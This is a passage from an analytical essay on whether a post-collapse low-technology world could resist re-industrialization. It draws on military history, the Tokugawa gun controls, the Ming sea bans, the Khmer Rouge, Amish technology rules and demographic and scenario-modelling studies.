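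An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a king has a revenue of 100 and a 90 percent chance of keeping the throne, so he can expect 90. Industry would raise his revenue to 150 but cut his chance of keeping the throne to 50 percent, so he could expect only 75, and he blocks it. Now suppose a neighboring state is building a modern army, and without industry his chance of keeping the throne falls to 40 percent. He can then expect only 40 if he blocks industry and 75 if he doesn't, so he allows it.

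Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that rulers are most likely to block development when they face little competition but could still lose power. Rulers who are completely secure have no need to block it, while those with strong competitors would risk too much by doing so. The tsars' government was slow to build railways before the Crimean War of the 1850s. Russia then lost that war on its own soil to Britain and France, which could supply their troops by steamship while Russian supplies came by cart. After the defeat, the government began building railways in earnest.

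### Would a single empire be safer?

Rivalry between states therefore limits how long any of them can refuse a useful technology. Mokyr similarly thinks that economies open to outside competition rarely get stuck with an inferior technique. A single empire would escape that pressure, and an isolated country might too, as Japan did until American warships arrived in 1853.

To be free of rivals for good, however, an empire would have to include every region that could industrialize. Relay riders covering 250 kilometers a day would need 40 days to carry an order 10,000 kilometers, and they could not cross an ocean. The Mongol Empire covered about a sixth of the world's land and began to split into rival states about thirty years after its founder, Genghis Khan, died.

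An empire without rivals would also have no particular reason to forbid industry. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, an emperor who felt entirely safe might welcome the extra revenue. Kaczynski expects any system that has defeated its outside enemies to break into factions, since its members no longer have a reason to stay united. If those factions went to war, they would have as much use for better guns as rival countries do.

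### Most farming societies did not try

If competition pushed societies toward industry as strongly as Kaczynski's theory suggests, they should have industrialized long before 1760. According to Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, war, disease or natural disaster ended every burst of growth before 1800 within a few generations. Incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, although Europeans acquired the printing press in between. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, judges that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to disrupt very much.

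The Nobel Prize's background paper on the award, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), sets out Mokyr's explanation. People knew what worked but rarely why, so they found it hard to use what they had learned from one invention to improve another. For example, in the nineteenth century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. His advice might have caught on sooner if he could have shown that bacteria were to blame.

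Rebuilders with good books would have less of this trouble, and their rulers would have a clearer idea of what to build. Thousands of ancient and medieval rulers wanted to beat their neighbors, but none had heard that an iron steamship could travel upriver against the current. The long history of stagnation is therefore a better guide to a world that has half forgotten industry than to one whose people still read about it.

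### When numbers stop mattering

Suppose one small country begins to rebuild and its neighbors want to stop it. We can estimate how much better its soldiers would have to be with a simple rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. If all the soldiers on each side can fire at all their enemies, an army's strength is each soldier's effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of the number of soldiers. An army of 10,000 facing 100,000 would then need soldiers 100 times as effective. In a narrow pass, where only a few can fight at once, strength is proportional to numbers, so soldiers ten times as effective would be enough.

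Better iron gives a much smaller advantage. A country with blast furnaces can equip more soldiers and cast more cannon, but its swords are no deadlier than good ones made by a village smith.

Gunpowder doesn't require industry. People can make it from charcoal, sulfur and saltpeter extracted from old dung heaps, and a bell founder can cast a bronze cannon. A low-technology world could therefore already be full of guns. If it had forgotten them, the first country to bring them back would have an advantage until its neighbors hired away a few of its gunners.

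The first useful steam engines were too heavy and burned too much coal to be used in battle. About a century passed before anyone sent a steamer to war. Steam eventually changed how troops and ships moved. A train could carry a regiment as far in an hour as the soldiers could march in a day, and a steamer could tow warships upriver against the wind.

Under Lanchester's rule, a small army needs less of an advantage per soldier if it can move between scattered defenders. If the 100,000 defenders are split evenly among ten garrisons that cannot reach one another in time, the small army can fight them one after another. By the same formula, it can then beat all ten if its soldiers are a little more than 10 times as effective, instead of 100.

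The telegraph adds to this advantage, since a commander who hears of an attack the same day can send troops to meet it. In 1857 British officers in the Punjab learned of a mutiny through a telegram from Delhi, and those at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before the soldiers could join it. Rebuilders might have telegraphs quite early, because a simple one needs little more than batteries and a lot of wire, though anyone with an axe can cut the line.

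Rifled artillery, which European armies adopted around 1860, is much harder to counter. Spiral grooves inside the barrel spin the shell, so a gun crew can hit targets well beyond the range of older cannon. Attackers with muskets would take heavy losses before they got close enough to fire. A farming society could copy a bronze cannon but not these guns, because making them requires accurate machine tools and, for the best of them, good steel.

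### What the First Opium War shows

In 1839 Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. China had about 400 million people and, on paper, about 800,000 soldiers. Britain never had more than about 20,000 soldiers and sailors there. Britain's iron steamer *Nemesis* needed only about six feet of water, so it could attack forts from shallow channels. In January 1841 a British force took the forts at Chuenpi, near Canton, killing nearly 300 defenders without losing a man. In the summer of 1842 steamers helped a fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crossed the river. Less than six weeks after the city fell, China signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports.

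China's soldiers were in garrisons all over the empire, and reinforcements had to walk. The British could choose where to fight, and they chose a place where they could threaten the capital's food supply.

The war is weaker evidence for how soon a small group would become unstoppable. Britain had some 27 million people, an empire in India and the world's strongest navy, most of which still moved by sail. It had also been industrializing for about eighty years. Britain already had James Watt's steam engines in 1793, when the Chinese emperor turned down its requests for more trade, but it accepted the refusal.

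Geography also made a great difference. In January 1842 Afghan fighters destroyed a British and Indian army of about 4,500 soldiers as it retreated from Kabul through mountains that steamers couldn't reach. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army as late as 1896, but it used modern rifles and cannon, many bought from Europeans. In a low-technology world, the rebuilders' enemies would have nobody else to buy such weapons from.

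These cases suggest that the advantage becomes decisive somewhere between the industrial levels of 1840 and 1870, and sooner along coasts and rivers than in mountains. If rebuilders reached the level of 1800 and then advanced at the original pace, their neighbors would still have roughly forty to seventy years to destroy their working industry. Rebuilders who knew what to aim for might shorten that dangerous period, especially if they concentrated on guns and steamers from the start.

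But rebuilders only need to defend themselves. An island with coal, iron and a few hundred good cannon might be safe long before it could threaten anyone else, because its enemies would have to carry their larger armies across the sea in wooden ships. Its neighbors might also copy its engines instead of attacking, and then the world would no longer be low-technology, even though no one had been conquered.

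## Have societies given up technologies and kept to it?

Governments have sometimes restricted technologies that their people already knew how to use. A low-technology world would need such restrictions on a much larger scale. The most cited example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which supposedly gave up guns for more than two centuries. Ming China stopped its great ocean voyages and banned private sea trade. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and put the population to work on the land. Rulers imposed the restrictions in all three countries, whereas groups such as the Amish limit their own use of machines by agreement.

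### Did Japan give up the gun?

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travelers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long series of civil wars. The island's lord bought two, and within two years smiths in several towns were making copies. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 percent of its troops carried firearms. The Tokugawa family took power as shoguns, or military rulers, in 1603 and defeated their last serious rivals in 1615.

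Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese gave up guns and went back to the sword. According to the historian Richard Watt's review, *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin's main reason was that samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, spear and bow, hated facing peasants who had learned to shoot in a short time. The government took control of gunmaking and allowed only a tiny output, and people gradually stopped using guns. In Perrin's account, this lasted until American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Perrin thought this proved that people can control a technology after they have invented it.

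Watt accepted the story but doubted its lesson, because Japan was then a closed feudal country enjoying a long peace. Historians of Japan reject much of the story itself.

The shogunate, the shogun's government, did restrict gunmaking. In 1607 it made the town of Nagahama the authorized center for guns and gunpowder, and it told the smiths there not to share their methods or sell a gun without reporting it. It later paid them whether they made guns or not, so they would have no reason to make illegal ones. But the smiths of Sakai, another gunmaking town, increased their output from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 in the 1660s, half a century after Japan had supposedly begun to give guns up. Their output did not fall to 500 a year or fewer until around 1700.

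Some figures that seem to show an earlier collapse make little sense as quoted. Nagahama's smiths supposedly made a total of 387 guns between 1625 and 1673, and 284 between 1706 and 1714. Those totals would mean that output rose from about 8 guns a year to more than 30. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, instead treats the earlier figures as yearly orders, for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. If the later figures are also yearly orders, the average fell from about 190 guns a year to about 140, which is far from abandonment.

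Most of the guns in Japan were old, and many belonged to farmers. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects Japanese historians' findings from the records of the domains, the territories of the lords who served under the shogun. In 1641 villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 firearms. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. After an uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The central government then replaced him, and the new lord gave the guns back in 1639. Farmers used them to keep boar and deer off the crops, and the lords lived on a share of the harvest.

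A common estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns for all of Japan is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be much higher if villagers often owned more guns than samurai did. The number of guns is important in Perrin's book because the book is about giving them up. The Nippon Foundation, in an account more sympathetic to Perrin, nevertheless describes the mistakes that specialists pointed out when they curtly dismissed the book as "a few minor factual errors".

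### What the shoguns did control

The Tokugawa government stopped guns from improving and mostly stopped people from using them on one another. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) finds that smiths kept supplying the shogun's arsenals while output and technology declined. Flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they never came into general use. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) explains that guns had taken on new roles that depended on who owned them. Villagers used them as farm tools and warriors carried decorated ones in processions, so neither group had much need of a better gun.

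Fear of punishment kept some people from shooting. In 1610 the shogunate announced that if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, it would kill everyone in the village. Enomoto mentions villages that owned hundreds of weapons and held back because of such threats. But lords and villagers also informally understood that neither would fire on the other, and during protests villagers used their guns only to give signals. Villages did most of the daily enforcement. When one man asked to keep using his gun for another year, his village judged him selfish and gave the gun to someone it trusted more.

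Many people evaded the rules. The government issued a licensing order in 1661 and had to repeat it in 1675. In the late 1830s, inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages in the region around the capital, and they generally registered the guns instead of punishing the owners. The government could safely be lenient about a matchlock in a farmhouse. In a low-technology world, one undiscovered ironworks might matter more than hundreds of hidden guns, although it would be much harder to hide.

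### Peace and closed borders

These controls would probably have failed in wartime. Japan had about 260 domains, and in the sixteenth century a lord who refused to buy guns would probably have lost his land to one who bought them. Kaczynski expects this kind of competition to wreck any agreement to hold back. The Tokugawa suppressed it. They made every lord spend part of his time in the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), which was so expensive that he had little money left for an army. His wife and heir had to live there permanently, in effect as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns going into the city and for lords' wives coming out.

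The shoguns also cut off foreign suppliers. In 1635 they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad or to build large seagoing ships, and from 1641 the only Europeans they allowed to trade were the Dutch, on an artificial island at Nagasaki.

Samurai contempt for guns probably mattered less. Lupusyonderboy suggests that it helped make the controls possible but was not the main cause. Even this smaller role is doubtful, because eight schools of shooting produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and the first Tokugawa shogun was famous as a good shot.

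Japan's shoguns had no engines or telegraphs, yet they kept 260 lords from starting an arms race for more than two centuries, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a low-technology world could last. But their territory was small enough for fast couriers to cover the 500 kilometers from Edo to Osaka in three or four days, and the sea kept most foreigners out. Even then, the shoguns often let a lord ignore much of what an order required, as long as he accepted it in public and kept his domain quiet. A ruler on another continent could just as easily pretend to be suppressing people who were trying to rebuild advanced technology.

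Perry arrived off Edo in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and the shogunate had nothing that could stop them. One Japanese writer argued in a memorandum, reproduced by MIT Visualizing Cultures, that insisting on seclusion could no longer keep the country safe. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships that autumn, according to the chronology at Samurai Archives. Shipwrights at Uraga, near Edo, then built a three-masted warship with ten cannon in less than eight months.

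The law had forbidden such ships for more than two hundred years, but shipwrights had lost surprisingly little of the ability to build them. They had kept up related skills by building coastal vessels. They also had foreign ships to study, which rebuilders in a low-technology world would not have. But their new warship was a sailing ship and was no match for a steamer.

Rearming also brought down the government that had enforced the controls. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves, and in 1868 an alliance of domains overthrew it.

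### China's ships

China banned private voyages before the Ming dynasty's famous expeditions began. In 1371 the first Ming emperor, worried about pirates and about rivals finding allies overseas, forbade his subjects to sail abroad. Foreign trade had to go through official missions that brought tribute to the court. A later emperor, Yongle, built an enormous state fleet. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, the first with about 27,000 men, and some of the ships reached East Africa.

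After 1433 the Ming court sent no more treasure fleets. The voyages were expensive, many officials disliked them, and the dynasty had Mongol enemies on its northern border. The court didn't need a law to stop others from sending such fleets, since nobody else could pay for one. In Kaczynski's terms this was organization-dependent technology, and it ended when the only organization supporting it lost interest. China kept its guns, a coastal navy, and extensive river and canal shipping.

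Private trade was much harder to stop, because any merchant with a seagoing junk could profit from it. The ban lasted in some form until 1567, but smuggling was widespread. From at least 1524, smugglers used the island port of Shuangyu, near Ningbo, to trade with Japanese, Southeast Asian and Portuguese merchants. In 1548 an official named Zhu Wan had the Ming navy destroy the port. He also pursued the rich local families who secretly backed the smugglers. Those families had friends at court, and within two years Zhu had lost his post and killed himself.

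Many smugglers turned to raiding instead, and the raids peaked in 1555. The Chinese called the raiders *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, but most of them were Chinese. One of their leaders, a former salt merchant named Wang Zhi, apparently helped bring the Portuguese to Japan in 1543. If so, China's ban on sea trade helped Japan acquire guns.

In 1567 the government legalized private voyages from Yuegang, a smuggling port in Fujian province, and the raids died down. No foreign power had forced the change. Much of the coastal land was too salty to farm well, so people there depended on the sea, and officials needed the help of families who were making money from the illegal trade.

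In an attempt to rebuild industry, a steelworks would resemble Zheng He's fleet. It needs the kind of money that only a state or a very rich landowner has, so a few decisions might be enough to prevent one. A small charcoal furnace or a crude steam pump would be more like the smugglers' junks, because many more people could build one, and some of them would have friends in the government.

The Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming, revived the sea ban. In 1661, to enforce the ban and cut off supplies to a rival regime that was taking over Taiwan, it ordered everyone to leave a strip of the southeastern coast about 15 to 25 kilometers wide. Soldiers burned the empty villages. The dynasty allowed private sea trade again in 1684, after it had conquered Taiwan.

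### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's communist movement, captured Phnom Penh on April 17, 1975, and immediately began marching some two million people out of the city. They emptied the other towns too. Their state, Democratic Kampuchea, abolished money and markets, closed most schools and hospitals, and forced nearly everyone to grow rice or dig canals, largely by hand. Armed cadres ran the work sites and killed people for disobeying or taking food, and often just for being educated.

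The rulers exempted themselves from these rules. They kept rifles, artillery, trucks and a few factories, and used radio to send orders and broadcast propaganda. They flew to Beijing and received weapons from China. At S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, the staff photographed inmates and typed up their confessions.

The Khmer Rouge did not reject industry in principle, either. Their plan for 1977 to 1980 called for exporting rice to pay for machinery, and they hoped to have an industrial economy within 15 to 20 years. They imposed hand labor on the country to industrialize it on their own terms, not to create a lasting low-technology society.

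Between about 1.5 and 2 million people died, out of a population of around 8 million. Many were executed, and the rest died of hunger, disease and overwork. Terror and bad planning explain much of this. For example, the government took rice from districts where people were starving, which a country doesn't have to do to give up tractors. But the leaders also moved an urban population onto the land within days and took away its medicine. Anyone who tried to impose a low-technology state quickly would face the same problem with billions of people.

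The regime lasted less than four years. It repeatedly attacked villages across the border in Vietnam, and in late December 1978 the Vietnamese invaded with more than 100,000 soldiers, supported by tanks and aircraft. They took Phnom Penh on January 7, 1979. Many survivors left the work sites at once to look for their families and go home. The Khmer Rouge had not ruled long enough to raise a generation that knew nothing else.

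### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people lost | What remained | Who enforced it, and how | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, guns | Use in war, and most improvement | Matchlocks and gunsmiths | Shogunate, lords and villages, with licenses and hostages | About 250 years | Foreign steam warships |
| Ming China, state voyages | The ocean-going fleet | Coastal navy, river shipping | The court, by refusing to pay | From 1433 | Never resumed under the Ming |
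| Ming China, private sea trade | Legal voyages abroad | Fishing, coastal boats, smuggling | Officials and the navy, with harsh penalties | 196 years, with many leaks | Smuggling, raids and local pressure |
| Democratic Kampuchea | City life, most medicine and machinery | The rulers' weapons, trucks and radios | Armed cadres, by terror | Under four years | Invasion by Vietnam |

Restrictions lasted longest where they caused ordinary people the least hardship. A Japanese farmer with an old matchlock had no reason to miss the flintlock, and few people in China had ever benefited from Zheng He's voyages. But the sea ban took away people's livelihoods, and they broke it constantly. Living without antibiotics or fertilizer would be a far greater hardship than any of the restrictions in Japan or Ming China, at least for people who knew what they were missing. Governments have since renounced some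 weapons by treaty, but they kept the industries that could make them.

### Rivals with better weapons

These restrictions each applied to one country, while other countries kept developing technology. Outsiders ended the restrictions in Japan and Cambodia. This is discouraging for a single country that wants to live without industry next to countries that have it. But a low-technology world would have no industrial navies, at least until some group of rebuilders created one. Without Perry, the Japanese controls might have lasted for many more centuries.

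Japan's limits on guns might also have broken down by themselves. In the early nineteenth century, more people lost their land, some joined armed gangs, and villagers began to use their guns as weapons again. The Chinese sea ban is a better example of that kind of failure, because it collapsed without a foreign invasion. Foreign merchants helped undermine the ban by making smuggling more profitable, but merchants could do the same in a low-technology world.

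Even if we generously assume that the Japanese system had no internal weaknesses, 246 years is a short test. A system with a constant 1 in 82 chance of failing from within each year would still have a 5 percent chance of lasting that long, so by the usual statistical standard Japan's record barely rules out a rate that high. A system with that rate has only even odds of lasting 57 years. For even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the rate would have to be about 1 in 14,000. To show by the same standard that the rate was below that, historians would need more than 40,000 years of restraint without a failure, or about 170 independent countries with records as long as Japan's.

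### Restraint that left no record

People tell Japan's story because the controls lasted so long, so it is also not a random example. There may be many other successes that nobody has heard of. The researcher Matthijs Maas makes this case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where he considers whether governments could hold back advanced AI. He argues that people remember the dangerous weapons governments built and largely forget the ones they abandoned. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered, he points out. In England, investors didn't put money into mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

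Many of Maas's other examples are projects that governments dropped before anyone had made them work, often because of cost or political infighting. It is easier to abandon an unfinished project, such as a nuclear-powered aircraft, than to refuse to build a steam engine that everyone knows can pump water out of a mine. Historians also dispute at least one of the successes Maas lists, "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban".

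A completely successful ban might leave no evidence. If a king forbade a new kind of loom and everyone obeyed, a chronicler would have no smugglers or trials to write about. An archaeologist who finds that a tool disappeared usually cannot tell whether people banned it, forgot how to make it or stopped needing it, which is why the argument about Tasmania's fishing spears is so hard to settle. Some failures must be missing from the record too, because a small society that gave up a useful weapon could have lost its land to a neighbor before anyone wrote down that it had given the weapon up.

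## Could shared belief hold it in place without force?

The rulers of Japan, China and Cambodia stopped people from doing things many of them wanted to do. A shared belief could change what people want. If nearly everyone thought building an engine was wicked, a low-technology world could do without inspectors everywhere and orders sent across oceans. Parents would teach the rule to their children.

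"Force" here means violence, prison, or the threat of either. Neighbors who refuse to eat with a rule-breaker apply a lot of pressure, but not force.

### Taboos that last without police

Observant Jews have avoided pork for more than 2,000 years. For most of that time they had no state of their own to enforce the rule, and they often lived among people who raised pigs and ate them. So a taboo can last for many centuries without a state to enforce it, even when the forbidden thing is easy to get.

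A taboo on industry might in some ways be easier to keep than one on eating pork. Survivors who blamed industry for a collapse would start with a strong motive, and their descendants would be giving up things they had never used. The taboo would also be harder to break in private, because a blast furnace needs woodcutters and carters, and any of them might object.

But a believer gives up little by avoiding pork. The medieval church's ban on lending at interest was much harder to obey, because merchants needed credit and lenders wanted payment for it. The church refused Christian burial to open moneylenders, yet bankers disguised interest as profit on currency exchange and theologians found more and more exceptions. By the end of the sixteenth century, several Protestant countries allowed moderate interest outright. A taboo on industry would be more like the ban on interest, since a king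 could hope to grow rich or win wars by breaking the taboo.

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early depiction of a taboo on machines. A traveler finds a country that destroyed its newer machines about four hundred years earlier, after a scholar convinced people that machines would one day supplant humanity. The traveler gets into trouble for carrying a watch. Even in the novel, the taboo also relied on force. Supporters and opponents of machines fought a civil war that killed half the population, the winners wiped out the opposition, and the law still punishes invention.

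### How the Amish decide what to use

The Amish, a Protestant group that began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, are the best-known living example of people who limit their technology by agreement. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026. They belonged to 3,285 church districts, most with 20 to 40 households.

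Each district has its own *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a set of usually unwritten rules. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains that the Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, forbid members to own cars, take electricity from public power lines, attend high school or join the military. Members promise to obey the Ordnung when they choose baptism as young adults, and they reaffirm it twice a year before communion.

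In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt (2015) writes that districts judge a device more by its effect on the community than by its efficiency, and worry most about devices that let people manage without one another. They don't consider electricity wrong in itself, but a wired house can run anything its owner plugs in. So a district first decides which devices it wants and then finds a limited source of power for each, such as propane for a refrigerator. Members may hire an outsider to drive them but may not own a car, because someone who has to ask for a ride still depends on other people.

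Often a member starts using a device before anyone has decided about it, and the bishop may let this continue for a while. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains that bishops decide what comes to a vote and can wait to see how a technology affects another district, but they do not dictate the rules. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, and people who want a change have to make the case for it.

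If the district decides against a device, its users have to give it up. Those who refuse face discipline and eventually excommunication. Other members then shun them, which can mean refusing to eat at the same table or do business with them, even within a family. People who leave before baptism usually aren't shunned, since they never took the baptismal vow.

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners gradually moved their phones closer to their shops. Builders started using cell phones in the early 1990s. Many Amish became alarmed when phones gained internet access. Nolt visited districts whose members had replaced their cell phones with cordless ones that cannot send texts or go online.

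These cases show resilience, because people tried a useful device, disliked the results and got rid of it without police involvement. Over the century, though, Amish use of telephones increased. A ban on industry would have to hold better than that, because an engine that one district accepts on trial can help its owners build more engines.

### What outsiders supply

One Amish shop in Lancaster County has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws, cordless drills and a refrigerated milk tank, according to Michigan Public (2013). All of this equipment depends on industry. Even the Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, who will not speak into a telephone, ask their neighbors to make calls for them.

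The Ordnung therefore limits how people use industrial goods, and it has never had to stop the rest of the world from making them. It might not even rule out the first steps toward industry. A village following the reasoning Nolt describes could well approve a steam pump shared by all its households.

Outsiders also provide many government services for the Amish. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that the Amish are exempt from the military draft, from schooling to age sixteen and from Social Security, the national pension system. American soldiers defend them anyway, American courts protect their farms, and they use some outside medical care. Stuhldreher (2016), in *21st-century pressures raise dilemmas, shift boundaries in Amish life*, reports that most Amish households now live on wages or a small business instead of farming, so many depend on outside customers. If everyone lived like the Amish,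 they would have to provide their own doctors and soldiers or do without them.

The population figures also leave out some of the failures, because Elizabethtown College counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy. In 1927 a congregation in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, split off in a dispute over how strictly to shun people who had joined other churches. Its members soon began driving cars, and their successors, the Beachy Amish, are not among the 421,200. If groups that accept cars are no longer counted as Amish, every group still counted will be one that refused them. In a low-technology world, the main risk would come from the groups that had dropped out.

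### Losing some of the children

Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church. The population has grown by 32 percent since 2017. Elizabethtown College says it doubles about every 20 years, but by the college's own estimates, doubling would take about 22 years at the average rate since 2017 and about 28 years at the past year's rate.

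With families that large, the church can lose 15 percent of its children and still double in a generation. Believers couldn't grow like that in a world at the limit of its food supply, because couples would raise only about two children to adulthood on average. If 15 percent of believers' children gave up the belief in each generation and none of their descendants returned to it, the share of believers would halve in a little over a century. After 500 years it would be about 4 percent. For half the population to still believe after 10,000 years, believers could lose no more than about one child in 580 in each generation.

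This is too pessimistic, because some doubters' children would return to the belief. If 1 percent of believers' children became doubters and half of doubters' children became believers, doubters would settle at about 2 percent of the population. In a world of 500 million, that is still 10 million people.

Fewer people might leave if there were no cars or hospitals to leave for. But the ability to leave may also help the Amish stay united. A comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a review of the political scientist Eric Kaufmann's forecasts of religious population growth, quotes an article by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran. They estimate that 18 to 24 percent of young Amish used to leave, compared with 10 to 15 percent more recently. They think the people least suited to Amish life leave and have their children elsewhere, so each generation is better suited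 to it than the last. Another commenter suggests the outside world may simply have become less attractive.

An Amish teenager who wants to be an engineer can move to Philadelphia. In a low-technology world, that teenager would have to stay among believers or join other doubters, and a community of doubters is a likely place for people to start rebuilding advanced technology.

### Could such groups inherit the world?

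The economist Robin Hanson thinks groups like the Amish may come to dominate the world without converting anyone. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that in about 40 years the economy will begin a decline lasting several centuries, and that innovation will pause as the world's population falls. *Bow To Our Future Overlords* adds that a shrinking economy would also lose the benefits of large-scale production. Meanwhile, insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, would keep growing until world population rose again. Refusing new technology is normally a handicap, but it matters little if nobody is inventing anything.

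Hanson allows for exceptions if human-level AI or much longer lives arrive before the pause, or if governments find a way to raise birth rates. AI already does some research work, so the first exception may well apply.

Even if the forecast is right and innovation pauses, the shrinking world would still have its existing technology, including power stations. It would lose them only if it ran short of the specialists who maintain them and later generations chose not to train more.

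It would also take centuries. The Amish would have to double slightly more than 14 times to grow from 421,200 to 8 billion. That would take about 280 years if they doubled every 20 years, and about 400 years at the past year's pace.

Few religious groups have kept up such growth. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson concedes that many young people leave these groups, which makes lasting growth uncertain. The *Retrospective* finds that most of the groups Kaufmann expected to grow have had falling birth rates, and that several have lost members. The Amish and other Old Order groups are an exception, but their farming families tend to be larger than their other families, so their growth may slow as farmland becomes less affordable. The *Retrospective* also notes that religious Europeans have had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population kept rising.

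The blogger Kevin Drum, in *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, says such groups have high fertility because they keep women at home and poorly educated. If so, their growth would slow wherever women got more schooling. Scott Alexander, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, accepts that a smaller population could mean less innovation but thinks other factors will probably outweigh this.

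Hanson compares these groups to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Several early Christian writers opposed military service, but when Christians took over the empire they took over its army too, and by the early fifth century the law barred pagans from imperial service. The Amish might also change if they became a majority, because they would have to take over the work that outsiders now do for them. They might train their own soldiers and engineers, or leave that work to people with fewer scruples.

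Hanson also assumes that countries lose little by resisting technology because innovation has stopped. Once one country started to rebuild, its neighbors would again be at a disadvantage if they held back.

### A world where ritual discourages machines

Astronomers who look for signs of technology on other planets need some idea of what a long-lived civilization might look like. To help them, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) develops ten scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now. Two of the scenarios have "collapsed into a stable state".

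The researchers began with three features of society and five of technology. One of the social features was whether one person, a few people, everyone or nobody rules the world. These eight features have 5,760 possible combinations. The researchers removed combinations whose parts seemed inconsistent and grouped similar ones, which left ten worlds. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted descriptions and arguments, but the researchers made the final judgments. They then worked out how people in each world would meet their needs and what traces their technology would leave. They assign no probabilities to the worlds, and say that others using the same method might get different ones.

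In "Restoration", one of the two collapsed scenarios, 4 billion people use simple, mostly local technology, but they also have radio, so the scenario is not a low-technology state as defined here. The other, "Living with the Land", is much closer to that definition. About 400 million people live by subsistence with simple tools and handicrafts and have no radio. Rituals and oral traditions give them a sense of belonging to nature and discourage them from using technology.

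The details of "Living with the Land" aren't fully consistent. The researchers assume that each person in every scenario uses 75 gigajoules of energy a year, which they consider enough for a high quality of life today. That is well above typical use in pre-industrial farming societies. The scenario also has a few powerful rulers and "unbridled competitive forces", conditions under which Kaczynski would expect somebody to break the taboo.

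"Stable" in this study means that population and energy use have stopped growing. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think such a world could last far longer than 1,000 years, but the main text describes no group that tries to rebuild industry. They assume that the rituals discourage technology, so the study doesn't show whether the rituals would deter a king determined to rebuild it.

### A simulation of the same world

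In a follow-up study, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated how often the civilization in each of the ten scenarios would collapse and recover over 1,000 years. Each civilization begins with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. When the stock runs out, the civilization collapses and stays inactive for a set time, after which part of the stock returns. In some scenarios, random disasters can also cause a collapse.

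"Living with the Land" starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so its world first collapses after 240 years. Its people then spend 100 years recovering and get back 10 percent of the original stock. Those 60 units last 24 years before the world collapses again, so each cycle takes 124 years. The remaining 760 years contain six full cycles, with 144 active years in total, and 16 years of a seventh recovery. The world is therefore active for 384 of the 1,000 years, or about 38 percent.

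Blanco and colleagues report 38.1 percent, averaged over 200 runs with slightly varied parameters. They also report about 6.6 collapses per run, while the hand calculation gives seven. The seventh comes in year 984, so a run with slightly longer recoveries would end before it.

The 38 percent depends heavily on the long first period. Once the cycle has started, the civilization is active for 24 years in every 124, or 19 percent of the time. Over 10,000 years, the same parameters give about 21 percent.

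All these parameters are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues derived most of them from the scenario descriptions and say the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Surprisingly, they give "Living with the Land", which they call a low-impact society, the fastest resource use of all ten scenarios. They also give it technology growth of 0.006 a year, tied for the fastest, although the earlier study they cite for this rate lists the scenario's growth only as "Stable".

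Changing these numbers would change the history considerably. If people used 0.6 units a year instead of 2.5, the first stock would last the whole 1,000 years and there would be no collapse. If they still used 2.5 but recovered 80 percent of the stock each time, they would be active for 70 percent of the period.

The 38 percent figure is the share of time the world is "active", which means only that some resources remain. That can include periods without industry, such as a world with only a village of potters. Recovery happens automatically after a fixed delay, so the model leaves out any decision to rebuild or refuse. Neither study models rebuilders or tests whether a taboo could stop them.

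### One dissenter or several hundred

A taboo doesn't have to convince everyone. How many exceptions it can tolerate depends on how many people it takes to rebuild industry.

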